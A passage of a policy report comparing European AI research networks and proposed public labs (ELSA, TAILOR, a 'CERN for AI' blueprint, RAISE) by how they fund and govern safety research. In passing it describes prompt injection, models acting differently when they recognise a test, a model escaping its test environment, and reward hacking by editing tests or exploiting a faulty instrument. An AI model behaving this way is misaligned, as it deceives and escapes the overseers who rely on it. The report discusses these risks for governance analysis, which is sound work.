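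A second result combines interpretability with proof. Software that explains an image classifier's decision usually highlights the pixels that mattered, but a tiny change to the image can scramble the highlights. In a 2025 paper, Anani and colleagues certify such explanations by "randomised smoothing". They add random noise to the image many times and keep what stays stable. The method can then guarantee that no disturbance below a given size will change whether a certified pixel is highlighted. Angelov (2026) lists the paper in *ELSA*, a slide presentation on the network.

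ELSA's privacy researchers worked on statistical methods with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. That limit also protects against a model repeating someone's data word for word. In 2023 ELSA reported that nobody had pre-trained a very large model this way with acceptable accuracy, although fine-tuning on a smaller sensitive dataset was feasible.

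Sorted by field, the two networks' work looks like this:

| Field | TAILOR | ELSA |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | One of the seven dimensions in its roadmap | First grand challenge: attacks on models and ways of testing against them |
| Privacy | One of the seven | Second grand challenge: learning from many owners' data without exposing it |
| Fairness | One of the seven | Studied together with accuracy, robustness and privacy, because improving one can harm another |
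| Formal verification | Closest match is the work on combining logic with learning | Certificates that bound how far a changed input can affect a result |
| Interpretability | Present as "explainability" | Part of the third grand challenge; large foundation models are listed as an unsolved case |
| Alignment | Not one of the seven, though "safety" is | Left aside in 2023, apart from robots that follow human instructions |

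ELSA deliberately left alignment aside. Its researchers write that the debate about alignment and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) deserves attention, but that they "focus on the imminent risks of the current technology".

*European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026* (Engel, 2025) reports that the Commission extended ELSA by a year, to 31 August 2026, and that by June 2025 the network had produced over 220 papers and given twelve small companies €60,000 each. Fifteen more institutions joined in September 2025. In April 2026, Angelov listed one follow-on project, ELLIOT, on foundation models that handle several kinds of data, along with a second bid under review, a doctoral programme in negotiation and an application to the German research ministry in preparation. His slides also list an advisory role in a "European frontier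 AI initiative", but they don't connect it to the similarly named EFAI laboratory.

### Is robustness the core of safety?

Many researchers in these networks think they have their priorities right. In June 2023, when several prominent scientists were warning of human extinction, the ELLIS board's *Our view on the global conversation about the societal risks of AI* urged technology leaders to address "the tangible issues raised by AI systems today". Some members made a milder case in *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, published in The Conversation, writing that it was not their place to forbid anyone to worry about "more exotic risks". Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take a related view in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously but think extreme positions about superintelligence get in the way of governing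 AI.

These arguments concern public attention. ELSA also makes a stronger technical argument, that calling a model "safe" means little without saying what it is safe against. Without a defined threat, developers patch each failure as it appears, which ELSA calls "Whack-A-Mole". Prompt injection supports this view, because the attacks worked even on models that companies had trained to behave well. The problem also grows with capability, since a hijacked assistant that can send email and run code does more damage than one that can only produce text.

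Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, worries that an AI system could fail dangerously without being attacked. In DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, he describes a system that pursues a target set by a human and invents subgoals that may help it reach the target but do too much harm. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) addresses such risks, and ELLIS lists the paper on its website, regardless of what its board wrote in 2023.

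The two sides differ most over whether anyone can specify the property that needs proving. An engineer can specify that a kitchen robot must slow down near people and keep its distance from them, and can then try to verify that it does, but no one knows how to specify "does what the user intends, even when nobody is checking" for a model with thousands of uses. The usual security approach would fail for the model at the benefits agency, because its inputs are ordinary and no outsider is attacking it. The Hugging Face break-in also began with the models under test.

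The moonshot's hub would need more than robustness research because it would build general models and connect some of them to robots. Robustness research may well be enough for a lab that builds image classifiers for hospitals. ELSA's researchers seem to have started looking beyond robustness. Angelov lists a panel on "Loss of Control" at an AI Office workshop on evaluating systemic risks, and a study with SaferAI, a French non-profit, of how AI affects cybersecurity risks. This work is advice to a regulator rather than a research programme on alignment, but the 2023 agenda included neither.

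### The five tests

Only the moonshot is a proposal for a lab. TAILOR and ELSA were grants to existing institutes, so the test on duties hardly applies to them.

| Test | Moonshot | TAILOR | ELSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Not shown: seven criteria, no research problems | Partly: a roadmap that includes explainability and safety | Pass, for interpretability and robustness testing; not for alignment |
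| Resources | Not shown: €100 billion with no share for safety | Partly: a grant for trustworthy AI, which is broader than safety | Pass: about €7.4 million, some of it for networking and start-ups |
| Duties | Not shown: models should meet the criteria, but no rule would stop a release | Hardly applies | Hardly applies |
| Oversight | Not shown: "European democratic control", with no named body | Not shown | Not shown: ethics, industrial and scientific boards, with no known power to stop a release |
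| Sharing | Not shown: returning scientists would spread expertise | Partly: published research, but no known duty to report failed tests | Partly: over 200 open-access papers, but no known duty to report failed tests |

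## The Centre for Future Generations blueprint

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that campaigns for a "CERN for AI", has tried to add the detail missing from the moonshot, which specified a price but no research problems to work on. It wants trustworthy AI to be the lab's main scientific mission, and it sets out how the lab would choose its research, guard its models and decide what to release.

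The proposal consists of two reports by largely the same people. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, September 2024), published seven weeks after von der Leyen proposed her research council, lists nine features that such a lab would need: several research bets on trustworthy AI, competitive computing power, strong leadership, agile but democratic governance, tiered security, private partners, central hubs for staff and chips, openness to non-EU countries, and a way of sharing the benefits. It puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, though the press release, *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024), gives only the upper figure. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institution's design, from its boards to its legal form.

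### What would count as trustworthy

Juijn and colleagues start from the EU's ethics guidelines, but add that nobody yet knows how to build an advanced model that people can trust, so this is a problem for scientists. The expert group that wrote the guidelines did not make that claim.

Petropoulos and colleagues focus on general-purpose AI because they expect general models to displace most specialised ones. Their main complaint is that people still cannot follow how such models make decisions. They argue that a hospital considering AI diagnostics needs a system it can rely on completely.

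Neither report contains a test for whether a model is trustworthy. The goal is sometimes a model that hallucinates less, sometimes one whose workings researchers can interpret, and sometimes a mathematical proof that the model cannot exceed set limits. A lab could greatly reduce hallucinations without getting any closer to such a proof, so how much the lab contributes to safety depends heavily on which research it picks.

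### The research bets

Juijn and colleagues do not want Europe to compete with American companies at the companies' own methods. They think these companies mostly copy each other and follow the path of least resistance, which is unlikely to lead to safe AI. The European lab would instead run three to ten programmes on neglected approaches and accept that some will fail. The 2024 report has four examples:

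- Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules, much as TAILOR proposed. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2, a language model suggests steps in a geometry proof and a rule-based program works out what follows from them.
- Safe-by-design systems would come with a proof that they cannot act outside specified limits. ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, has put £59 million into this.
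- "Bounded" systems would imitate human reasoning, so that they do not behave in unpredictable ways.
- Mechanistic interpretability looks for meaningful patterns inside a model. The AI company Anthropic manipulated one such pattern in its model Claude, which then tried to steer every conversation towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers could use the same technique to push a model towards honesty.

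Interpretability and safe-by-design work are clearly safety research. The neurosymbolic bet is at least as much about capability as safety, since a model that makes fewer reasoning errors is more useful to everyone, including someone planning a cyberattack. The safe-by-design bet has the same difficulty as ELSA's proofs, because someone has to specify the limits first.

Petropoulos and colleagues later sorted the lab's work into four areas:

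| Area | Examples | Safety or capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Interpretability, including whether a model's written reasoning is faithful; architectures with provable limits; more reliable reasoning | Mostly safety, though better reasoning is also a capability |
| Scaling | Large "trustworthy foundation models"; models for materials science; a European health dataset | Mostly capability, with safety methods built in if the foundational work produces any |
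| Applied | Cybersecurity, laboratory robots, management of renewable power grids | Capability; the cybersecurity tools could help defenders or attackers |
| Hardware | Energy-efficient chips, AI sensors, tamper-resistant chips that help verify how their owners use them | Mostly capability, apart from the verification chips |

Neither list mentions alignment research by name, although the proofs and the bounded systems have a similar aim. The foundational examples also omit evaluation, which the 2024 report places in a separate risk unit.

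### A quarter for foundational research

The 2024 budget totals €31.5 billion, none of it set aside for safety. Of the total, €13 billion would buy 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, €5 billion the connections between them, and €6.5 billion the buildings and cooling. Another €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year each, and the remaining €2.5 billion would cover energy and other running costs.

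In the 2025 blueprint, Petropoulos and colleagues want the lab to reserve at least 25% of its compute and its staff spending for foundational programmes, because otherwise resources "might naturally drift toward quick wins". Under the 2024 budget, that would be 50,000 of the superchips and about €1.1 billion for staff over three years. If buildings, connections and energy count as compute, the reserved share totals roughly €7.6 billion, about a thousand times ELSA's grant.

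This commitment is serious but less strict than it appears. The lab's directors could spend the whole quarter on better reasoning and none on interpretability. A programme can also belong to several areas, so a large training run with a few interpretability researchers attached might count towards the quota. The blueprint therefore reserves nothing for safety research alone, and the actual share would depend on the directors. The lab could spend three quarters of its resources on other work, although the Centre for Future Generations promises on its campaign page to make Europe "a global hub for AI safety".

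### How a programme would start, run and end

The blueprint's research structure comes from ARPA (now DARPA), the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. An ARPA-style agency hires unusually able programme directors, gives each an ambitious problem and a deadline, and lets them fund whoever might solve it. The directors can back rival approaches at once and move money away from those that do poorly. Petropoulos and colleagues think the lab would justify its cost even if only about 10% of its programmes met their goals.

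Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a model's internal computations reveal that it has recognised a test, which was the problem with the benefits agency's model. Her programme would go through these stages:

1. She answers an open call. If the lab likes the idea, she becomes a programme director on probation.
2. She spends three months refining the plan with a panel of independent experts. She has to say what resources she needs, how to measure success and when to check progress. The panel then recommends for or against.
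3. The lab's leadership decides. If it approves the programme, it also assigns a security tier and chooses between a network of outside teams and a single team in-house. Sensitive work would nearly always stay in-house.
4. She awards grants, sets challenges and picks partners with little red tape. The panel keeps reviewing the programme and advising the Director of Research.
5. After five to seven years the programme ends, and the lab publishes the results, licenses them or, rarely, turns them into a product of its own.

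The design suits safety research because nobody knows which approach will work, and a lab that backs several is less likely to miss it. Milestones are harder to assess in safety research than in a power-grid programme, which can show that the electricity supply was not interrupted. If the researcher's instrument finds no sign that a model has recognised a test, the model may be honest or the instrument may be faulty, and a panel would struggle to tell which. Panels that want visible progress may therefore favour programmes that produce working systems.

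### Who could stop a dangerous project

The blueprint has several layers of oversight:

| Body | Who sits on it | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Member Representative Board | One political representative per country, perhaps with a Commission representative as tie-breaker | Large scale-ups and releases, which need its approval; it can also replace the Executive Director |
| Mission Alignment Board | Independent members who propose their own successors | Nothing directly; it audits the lab, publishes part of what it finds and advises on new programmes |
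| Scaling and Deployment Board | Independent experts whom the member board appoints | Nothing expressly; it advises on scaling and release, and helps enforce the safety rules |
| Programme panels | Independent experts whom the Director of Research appoints | Nothing directly; they evaluate programmes and make recommendations |
| Leadership | An Executive Director and directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations | Probably any programme, since the Executive Director can overrule the others |

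The member board has real control over releases. Major decisions need a supermajority of votes, weighted partly by how much each country has paid in. If a release counts as a major decision, a minority of worried governments could block it.

A supermajority rule is much less helpful for stopping work that has already begun. If the researcher's team discovered in the third year that its model could escape from the test environment, no body on the list would have express power to halt the programme. The Executive Director presumably could, but the member board stays out of daily operations and gets only quarterly reports. The Hugging Face break-in also happened during a test, when there was no release for a board to veto.

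The missing rule might go into the lab's Safety and Security Framework, which would set capability thresholds and the safeguards that apply once a model crosses them. For example, a model that becomes too helpful in synthetic biology might need closer monitoring in use and better protection against theft. Petropoulos and colleagues refer to the draft Code of Practice because the blueprint predates the final version. They would build on the voluntary frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they leave the thresholds for the lab to set.

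The blueprint also gives the Scaling and Deployment Board too many jobs. The board would help write the framework, share responsibility for following it from day to day, and audit whether the lab had followed it. The Mission Alignment Board would be a better auditor because it would not be checking its own work. The five founding directors include one for security but none for safety, so it isn't clear who in the leadership would argue for delay.

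A second document, the Responsible Governance Plan, would set out how the lab's own rules change as AI improves. It would define triggers, such as a level of capability above which each release needs extra oversight. Setting these in advance makes sense, because a lab that has just trained a valuable model is poorly placed to decide how much supervision it needs. These triggers have also not been written yet.

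### Security tiers and the release of models

The lab would do most of its research in an open lower tier and keep sensitive work in a guarded upper one. Juijn and colleagues define the tiers with a scale from RAND, an American think tank, which matches each security level (SL) to the attackers it should keep out:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Attackers' rough budget | Use in the lab |
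|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Lower tier |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | $10,000 | Lower tier |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Upper tier |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers | $10 million | Upper tier |
| SL5 | The same hackers' top-priority operations | $1 billion | Possible later |

The upper tier would hold the risk unit, some defensive technology and models that exceed the lab's risk thresholds. Juijn and colleagues expect a lab of this size to attract attackers with budgets of $1 million to $10 million. Yet their immediate priority for protecting model weights is SL3, which on RAND's scale stops only attacks at the lower end of that range. They ask for SL4 in staff vetting and accept that the lab may need SL5 later.

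The blueprint places interpretability research in the lower tier, where private companies could take part. This works for small or public models. But interpretability researchers need access to a model's weights, and the models most in need of inspection would be in the upper tier, so some of the lab's most important safety work would have to move there too.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose three stages for releasing models, each for more dangerous models than the last. The lab would start by publishing its models' weights. If a model were too risky for that, the lab would license the weights to "qualified firms" in return for funding. Above some extreme threshold, the lab would keep the weights and let customers use the model only on the lab's own servers.

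This order is sensible because a lab cannot recall weights it has published. The licensing stage looks weakest, since thieves need to break into only one of the firms that hold a copy. Juijn and colleagues would require governments to meet strict cybersecurity standards before seeing upper-tier research, and the lab could ask the same of licensees.

Findings, by contrast, would be open by default, and a team that hid information without a clear security reason could lose its programme. Petropoulos and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers, publishing safety assessments, and disclosing the capabilities and goals of models still in training. Such disclosure would go further than the Code of Practice.

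### Outside evaluators and the AI Office

The risk unit, which Juijn and colleagues call RAID (Risk Assessment, Information sharing and Disclosure), would be the lab's main centre for evaluation. It would test frontier models, collect incident reports from companies and pass warnings to the right authority, but it would deal with deceptive or autonomous behaviour itself. It would work with outside evaluators but stay independent of regulators, so that companies would not fear reporting their mistakes.

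The 2025 blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues does not mention RAID. It provides for external reviews of programmes at milestones, but does not require an outsider to test a model before its release. By the centre's own standards, the lack of a testing requirement is a serious omission. In its later report *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, the centre argues that developers who test their own models have "a clear conflict of interest", and that outside testers who depend on a developer's goodwill have a reason to be lenient. Public ownership doesn't remove this problem, because a public lab's managers can be just as keen as a company's to see their model pass.

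The AI Office has no role in the blueprint either. Petropoulos and colleagues mention it mainly to warn that EU institutions struggle to hire technical experts. Without a rule of its own, the lab would have no obligations to the Office or outside evaluators beyond those in the AI Act and the Code.

### Does Europe need a public lab for this?

The centre's central argument is that companies will not solve the problem of trustworthy AI and regulation cannot, so a public lab must.

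Juijn and colleagues support the claim about companies with examples. Microsoft rushed out a chatbot that tried to persuade users to leave their partners. OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems, but failed to deliver it and later disbanded the team. But these cases don't measure how much safety research the industry does as a whole.

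In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, submitted to the Commission in 2025, the Centre for Future Generations claims that other industries spend 50–90% of their research budgets on safety, while the AI industry spends about 2%. The think tank takes these figures from one of its own earlier reports, and they depend heavily on what counts as safety research. A drug trial, for example, tests both whether a medicine is safe and whether it works, so counting the whole trial as safety research produces a very high share.

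The research bets are partly evidence against the claim. The main example of interpretability work is Anthropic's, and all three safety frameworks that Petropoulos and colleagues want to build on come from companies. A public lab would add more by working on what companies neglect. Petropoulos and colleagues agree in principle, and would fund only work that others are unlikely to do. The centre's submission includes topics that fit this better than interpretability, such as getting models to report their beliefs accurately and reducing the risks of AI systems interacting with one another.

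The case against relying on regulation is stronger, since Article 55 does not require anyone to improve the tests. Juijn and colleagues add that a developer can ignore the EU market and still produce a model that criminals use against Europeans. They also complain that seven years would pass between the AI Act's first draft and its last high-risk rules in 2027, a date the Digital Omnibus has since moved to August 2028. Regulation can still create demand for research. In *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, the Centre for Future Generations itself wants EU certification standards to help build an industry of independent evaluators.

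Even if companies and regulators both fall short, Europe could support safety research without a €30 billion lab, by giving researchers large grants, as ARIA and Schmidt Sciences do, and renting computers for them. Juijn and colleagues reply that interpretability now needs a lot of compute, that top researchers go where they can get chips, and that a method must work on large models to be useful. These arguments justify a big computing budget for safety research, but they are a weaker case for training frontier models. Juijn and colleagues partly concede this, saying that the lab should mostly build on open models if those kept up with the best closed ones. They would have it train its own frontier models if the next generation became too dangerous to publish.

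### Would another frontier lab add to the race?

Juijn and colleagues describe AI development as a race in which companies cut corners on safety, yet they urge Europe to join it and warn that this may be its last chance to catch up. A critic could fairly object that a new frontier lab would give American and Chinese developers another rival, and so less reason to slow down for tests.

Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, come closest to answering this. They argue that a lab built to benefit society rather than shareholders would avoid many of the dangerous pressures on AI companies. But representatives of states would run this lab, and the centre writes in *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* that competing states also have incentives to put speed before safety.

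The plans for the lab's hardware cast doubt on another answer, that it would take different scientific routes and not chase the leaders. The 200,000 superchips were supposed to make it competitive with the leading companies by 2026, and Petropoulos and colleagues want it to be able, one day, to extend the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems. Juijn and colleagues also hope that the lab's openness would start a "race to the top" among other developers, but that would depend on how much influence it had.

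This objection matters more if the lab succeeds. A lab that fell behind, as the LessWrong critic of such projects predicted, would hardly alarm OpenAI, but if it caught up, the objection would be strong and the centre's replies would look weak. The best response may be the hardware programme's work on chips that let rival states verify how others use their computers. These could help the states agree to slow down, although the centre admits that the technology is unproven.

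### A lab that has to pay for itself

The lab is also expected to make money. Juijn and colleagues write that it must be designed to pay for itself if the EU borrows to build it, and Reddel and Pataki suggest paying dividends to members. Petropoulos and colleagues want it to improve Europe's competitiveness "from day one". These expectations might lead managers to neglect safety research, as the centre says companies do.

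The centre's main reply is that safety has commercial value because widespread adoption requires trustworthiness, particularly in sectors such as manufacturing and pharmaceuticals, where failures are expensive. This is persuasive for faults that customers notice. A hospital will pay for a model that invents fewer diagnoses, but it is much less likely to pay extra for research into whether the model behaves differently when tested, because a model with that fault looks fine in the hospital's own trials.

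The blueprint also includes some structural safeguards. Companies would advise the lab but not govern it, and the 25% floor would protect foundational research from pressure for quick results. Juijn and colleagues expect some corporate partners to try to trade trustworthiness for speed, and they leave the lab's leadership to design guardrails.

The funding schedule puts these protections at risk. The initial money lasts three years and a programme lasts five to seven, so the lab would have to ask for more before its first safety programmes were finished. Petropoulos and colleagues recognise that it needs long-term funding and point to the original CERN, whose members commit for at least seven years. They also expect that selling access to the most dangerous models could bring in more than the research programmes cost, in which case the lab would earn most from the models it had most reason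 to withhold.

A smaller ARPA-style project already includes a role for private money. SPRIND, a German innovation agency that the centre cites as a model, planned a competition starting in July 2026 to create three European frontier labs, according to Next Frontier AI, the initiative behind it. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition to build Europe’s first frontier AI* reports that each winner should be ready to raise €1 billion from outside investors after 24 months. Investors will then have a large say in what the labs work on. The centre's lab would stay under public control, but ministers who had spent €30 billion might be as impatient for results as private investors.

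### What the centre asked of RAISE

In its 2025 submission, the Centre for Future Generations asked the Commission to turn RAISE into the research arm of its proposed lab. RAISE would have a central hub with its own researchers and a network of ARPA-style programmes across Europe. It would be independent of the Commission, perhaps as a Joint Undertaking like EuroHPC. This would let it pay competitive salaries and start quickly. EuroHPC was running ten months after it was proposed. Hoos and Irgens want an international treaty instead, which the centre considers too slow.

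The centre also wanted RAISE to become the main user of the public share of computing time in the AI factories and gigafactories. Until the gigafactories were ready, RAISE's researchers could start in the smaller computing centres and on rented machines.

The submission is vaguer on safety than the blueprint. RAISE "could initially invest a substantial amount" in trustworthiness, with no minimum, and most of its work would shift to applications as "the trustworthiness challenge is addressed". The centre does not say who would decide when that had happened. There is no agreed test for trustworthy AI, so managers could declare success whenever they wanted to move on to applications.

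The Commission made RAISE a virtual institute, without the central lab that the centre had asked for. In *the RAISE trilemma*, its press release of 9 October 2025, the centre complained that the strategy was "trying to do too many things at once" and said Europe should choose between computing time for academics, an ARPA-style agency and a true frontier lab. The complaint is reasonable, but the centre's own design combines the agency and the lab.

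### The five tests

Since both reports are proposals, a pass here means only that the lab would pass if its founders adopted the text as written.

| Test | Result | What the founders would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Pass for interpretability and provable limits; evaluation appears only in the 2024 report | Named programmes on alignment and evaluation |
| Resources | Partly: at least 25% of compute and staff spending for foundational research, with no minimum for safety | A separate minimum for safety, and a rule on what counts towards it |
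| Duties | Partly: three release stages and a safety framework, but no thresholds | Thresholds, and rules for training and testing as well as release |
| Oversight | Pass for major releases, which the member board must approve | A named body that can halt a running programme at once, and an auditor that did not help write the rules |
| Sharing | Partly: openness by default and partly public audits, but no express duty to report failed tests | A duty to send failed tests and incidents to the AI Office or a similar authority |

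## RAISE, the Commission's version of a CERN for AI

In March 2024, before the Centre for Future Generations published either of its reports on a central laboratory, the Commission's scientific advisers recommended an institute spread across Europe. RAISE largely follows their advice but adds a branch for research on AI itself, which they had barely considered. Any safety research programme would most naturally belong in that branch.

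### What the scientific advisers wanted

In July 2023 the Commission asked its Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, seven senior academics from different fields, how to speed up the responsible use of AI in research. The group's chair, Nicole Grobert, told Science|Business, a research policy news service, that "the pressure to finish was enormous".

*Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), by the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, proposes a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS). It would give publicly funded researchers in every discipline computing power, cloud storage, curated data, specialist colleagues and training. EDIRAS would have no single flagship goal and would give special attention to fields that still make little use of AI. The advisers did not say what it would cost.

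EDIRAS would exist to help scientists use AI, so the advisers consider reliability from the user's point of view. They want shared standards for how researchers collect, select and document data, and watermarks that distinguish AI-generated data from real measurements. They also recommend research on how to benchmark models, and public models transparent enough for other scientists to reproduce results. They say commercial models are too opaque for that.

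The advisers' least familiar recommendation is "epistemic evaluation", which roughly means working out what kind of knowledge a model can provide. For example, a model that forecasts rainfall well may be enough for a flood agency but useless to a physicist testing a theory of how clouds form, because it does not show why the rain falls. They expect the answers to differ between disciplines.

They also worry about misuse, such as hacking or the development of bioweapons, and recommend tools for assessing and reporting it. They recommend a permanent unit to monitor the risks of AI in research, because the AI Office covers only AI in general.

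Some of this is close to interpretability and evaluation research. But scientists mostly need to know whether a tool gives the right answers, while alignment researchers also worry about models that behave well only when someone is checking. The advisers mention an earlier foresight exercise that imagined a CERN for AI that would do research "with and into AI" and ensure its robustness, but the institute they propose is for research with AI.

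### Where the €107 million goes

The European Commission restored research into AI when it designed RAISE. *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science*, which the Commission adopted on 8 October 2025, gives the virtual institute two pillars. "AI in science" helps other disciplines use AI, much as EDIRAS would have done, and "science for AI" supports basic research on AI itself.

The strategy promises that RAISE will ensure "robust, safe and trustworthy AI development" and support systems that are explainable, reliable and "aligned with human rights and societal values". But the strategy does not bind the laboratories that receive the money, so the texts of the funding calls are better evidence of what they must do.

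The RAISE pilot began in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme (European Commission, *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'*, 2025). Most of its calls are in the Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027*. The budget for doctoral networks below comes from Science|Business (2025).

| Call | Budget | What the Commission asks for on safety or reliability |
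|---|---|---|
| "Science for AI" network | €17 million | Nothing by name |
| Network for materials science | €15 million | Standards and benchmarks for AI models in the field |
| Network for agriculture and environmental pollution | €12.8 million | The same |
| Doctoral networks | About €30 million | Nothing in the Commission's summary, which describes training in AI-driven scientific methods |
| Automated laboratories, starting with materials science | €29 million | "Safe and trustworthy" systems with human oversight |
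| Automated laboratories for food research | €3 million | The same |

These budgets add up to €106.8 million, so they seem to account for the whole pilot. About 16% goes to research on AI itself, and the rest helps scientists use AI in other fields. A €30 million call for scientific foundation models and €3 million for a secretariat seem to be additional. Euro-BioImaging, a European network of imaging facilities, reports that in November 2025 the Commission invited a consortium called SCIANCE to prepare a grant for coordinating RAISE.

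Horizon Europe is to contribute up to €600 million, more than five times the pilot's budget, to reserve computing time for scientists and start-ups at the AI gigafactories. These are large computing centres that the EU plans to support. An interpretability team could presumably apply for some of this time, but the Commission has not announced a share for safety research, so the team would compete with all other applicants.

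### The "Science for AI" call

The €17 million will go to a single consortium of leading AI institutes. Its members must act together as a distributed "European AI Institute", according to the topic text in *Apply AI*, from Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU digital research funding. The institutes must write a research agenda "towards the next frontier in AI (in 5 years)", with targets and milestones, then carry out a joint research programme with doctoral students and postdocs. During the first year, they must also invite other laboratories to collaborate.

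The Commission's stated reasons for wanting this network are technological sovereignty, European leadership, excellent research and talented staff. The words safety, alignment, interpretability and trustworthiness do not appear in the text or in the official copy of the scope in CORDIS's *Apply AI*. The text does not mention robustness or ethics either. A consortium could therefore meet every stated requirement without proposing any safety research.

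The omission is odd because the Commission had described the same pillar differently two months before it published the call. Its Apply AI Strategy, the plan for industry that it adopted alongside the science strategy, says that "Science for AI" will support basic research on core AI capabilities, "in particular safe and secure frontier AI", and that Europe needs frontier models and AI agents with safety and security as "integral features". The topic text refers to this strategy, but an applicant would have to follow the reference to learn that safety was supposed to be a priority.

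The work programme adds little about safety or trustworthiness. In its introduction to the AI in science call, the Commission uses "robust" once, to describe collaboration. That introduction covers the other five topics in the table. The "Science for AI" topic is in a separate part, the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025) for digital technology, industry and space, where general aims may also apply to it.

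The Commission wanted the scientists to set the agenda themselves, which may explain why it didn't include a safety requirement. A long list of compulsory subjects would have left them less room to do so. Many of the institutes able to bid have worked on robustness or explainability before, some of them in TAILOR or ELSA, so they would probably include some safety research anyway. But the Commission explicitly asked for safe and trustworthy systems in its calls for automated laboratories, and it could have added a line to do the same for RAISE.

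The text contains one strict rule, which is about ownership. If a member of the winning consortium wants to sell its results or license them exclusively, it must first notify the authorities, who can object for up to four years after the project ends. The rule has a trigger and a consequence, as a good safety rule would.

### One winner, not yet named

Four consortia applied by the 15 April 2026 deadline. The Commission rejected one bid as inadmissible and another as ineligible. The remaining two each requested about the full €17 million, and the Commission chose one and put the other on a reserve list.

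The funding threshold was 12.5 points out of 15, which suggests that the winner scored exactly that. Only one of the other eleven topics in the same round had a lower threshold, and it attracted a single proposal. Few groups of institutes are large enough to bid for a network like this, so the number of bids is a poor measure of interest in the subject. RAISE's materials science network had five bids, according to Ideal-ist's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science (RAISE pilot) (RIA)*, and the network for agriculture and pollution had six.

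Ideal-ist posted the results in late November 2026 without naming the winner, and estimated that the Commission would sign the grant agreement by 15 December. The agreement will be important because a Horizon Europe grant commits the participants to the work they proposed. If the winning bid contains a work package on alignment, the network will have to do it, even if the Commission left alignment out of the call. The full research agenda will come later, since writing it is one of the project's tasks.

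If a researcher costs €100,000 a year, the €17 million budget would pay for about 40 people for four years, with nothing left for equipment. That is a respectable research group, and if even a quarter of them worked on interpretability, they could produce valuable results. But the budget could not pay for training a frontier model, so the network would need a great deal of free computing time to train one, for example from the gigafactories.

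### Safety in the calls for automated laboratories

The Commission is most specific about safety in the part of RAISE that funds automated laboratories, which has a budget of €32 million, nearly twice that of the "Science for AI" network. In 2027, applicants will propose projects to build "closed-loop" systems, in which a model chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the model uses the result to choose the next experiment.

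Applicants have to include human oversight "to ensure accuracy, safety, and ethical compliance", and their systems should be secure and robust by design. The Commission also suggests research on AI agents that plan and learn within a "validated safe pipeline".

These requirements could lead projects to work on alignment problems. Suppose a model searches for a better battery material, and its developers reward it for every rise in measured capacity. If one instrument reads too high at a certain temperature, the model may learn to run its experiments at that temperature. This is reward hacking, as when a coding model edits the tests it is meant to pass, and a chemist who looked only at the capacity figures might not notice for weeks. Working out how to prevent it would be useful safety research.

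The Commission asks for safe laboratory systems but does not require projects to do safety research to achieve them. A team could instead fit an emergency stop, have a technician approve each batch and spend the rest of its grant on robots. The benchmarks for materials science and agriculture do not have to involve safety research either. They may measure how accurately a model predicts a crystal's properties without testing how the model behaves.

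ERA Portal Austria's *European Commission adopts main Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027* (2025) describes the whole €90 million AI in science call as funding for "trustworthy AI applications". The topic texts support that description much better for the automated laboratories than for the networks.

Horizon Europe can support safety research in other ways. The European Research Council has spent more than €2 billion on AI research since 2007, and alignment researchers can apply there because it lets scientists propose their own subjects. The Commission has also put over €100 million into nine networks of AI laboratories. ELSA, whose funding ran until August 2026, is a clearer example of a safety programme than anything in RAISE, although its grant was less than half the size of the "Science for AI" budget.

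### Rules for using AI, and research on AI

Much of what the Commission calls responsible AI in science is advice to researchers. The main document is the *Living Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Research*, first published in 2024. The Commission presents the guidelines as a response to problems such as plagiarism, made-up citations and unchecked passages in scientific papers. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission presented their most extensive revision yet at the second AI in Science Summit, in Dublin in October 2026.

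Such guidelines are useful because they change how researchers use AI. A biologist who asks a chatbot to summarise the literature should know that she must check the references and tell her readers how she used the tool. But her checks don't change how many references the chatbot invents. Reducing that number requires research on the model itself. This limitation matters more for faults that even a careful user can't see, such as a model acting differently when it recognises a test.

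The Commission wants the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, to open a hub in 2027 to monitor and evaluate AI models for important scientific fields, together with the AI Office. This work may include reviewing existing tests and developing new measures of performance and trustworthiness.

The hub could partly fill a gap in the AI Act. In introducing this work, the Commission refers to Article 2(6), which exempts models whose sole purpose is scientific research, so the hub might examine models that the Act does not cover. So far, the Commission has not said that laboratories must submit their models, or what would happen to a model that did badly.

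The Commission acknowledges that AI models for biology are becoming more capable, that people could misuse them, and that this calls for "special mitigation measures". It also calls for strong methods to evaluate their safety. The chief scientific advisers had asked for tools to report this kind of misuse. But the Commission then lists its life sciences strategy, its data strategy and AI factories for the life sciences, which it presents as support for the uptake of AI in biotechnology. For risk assessment, it refers providers of general-purpose models to the AI Act and the Code of Practice. A specialised model that only designs proteins may not be general-purpose, and one used solely for research would be exempt anyway.

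### What companies pledged in Dublin

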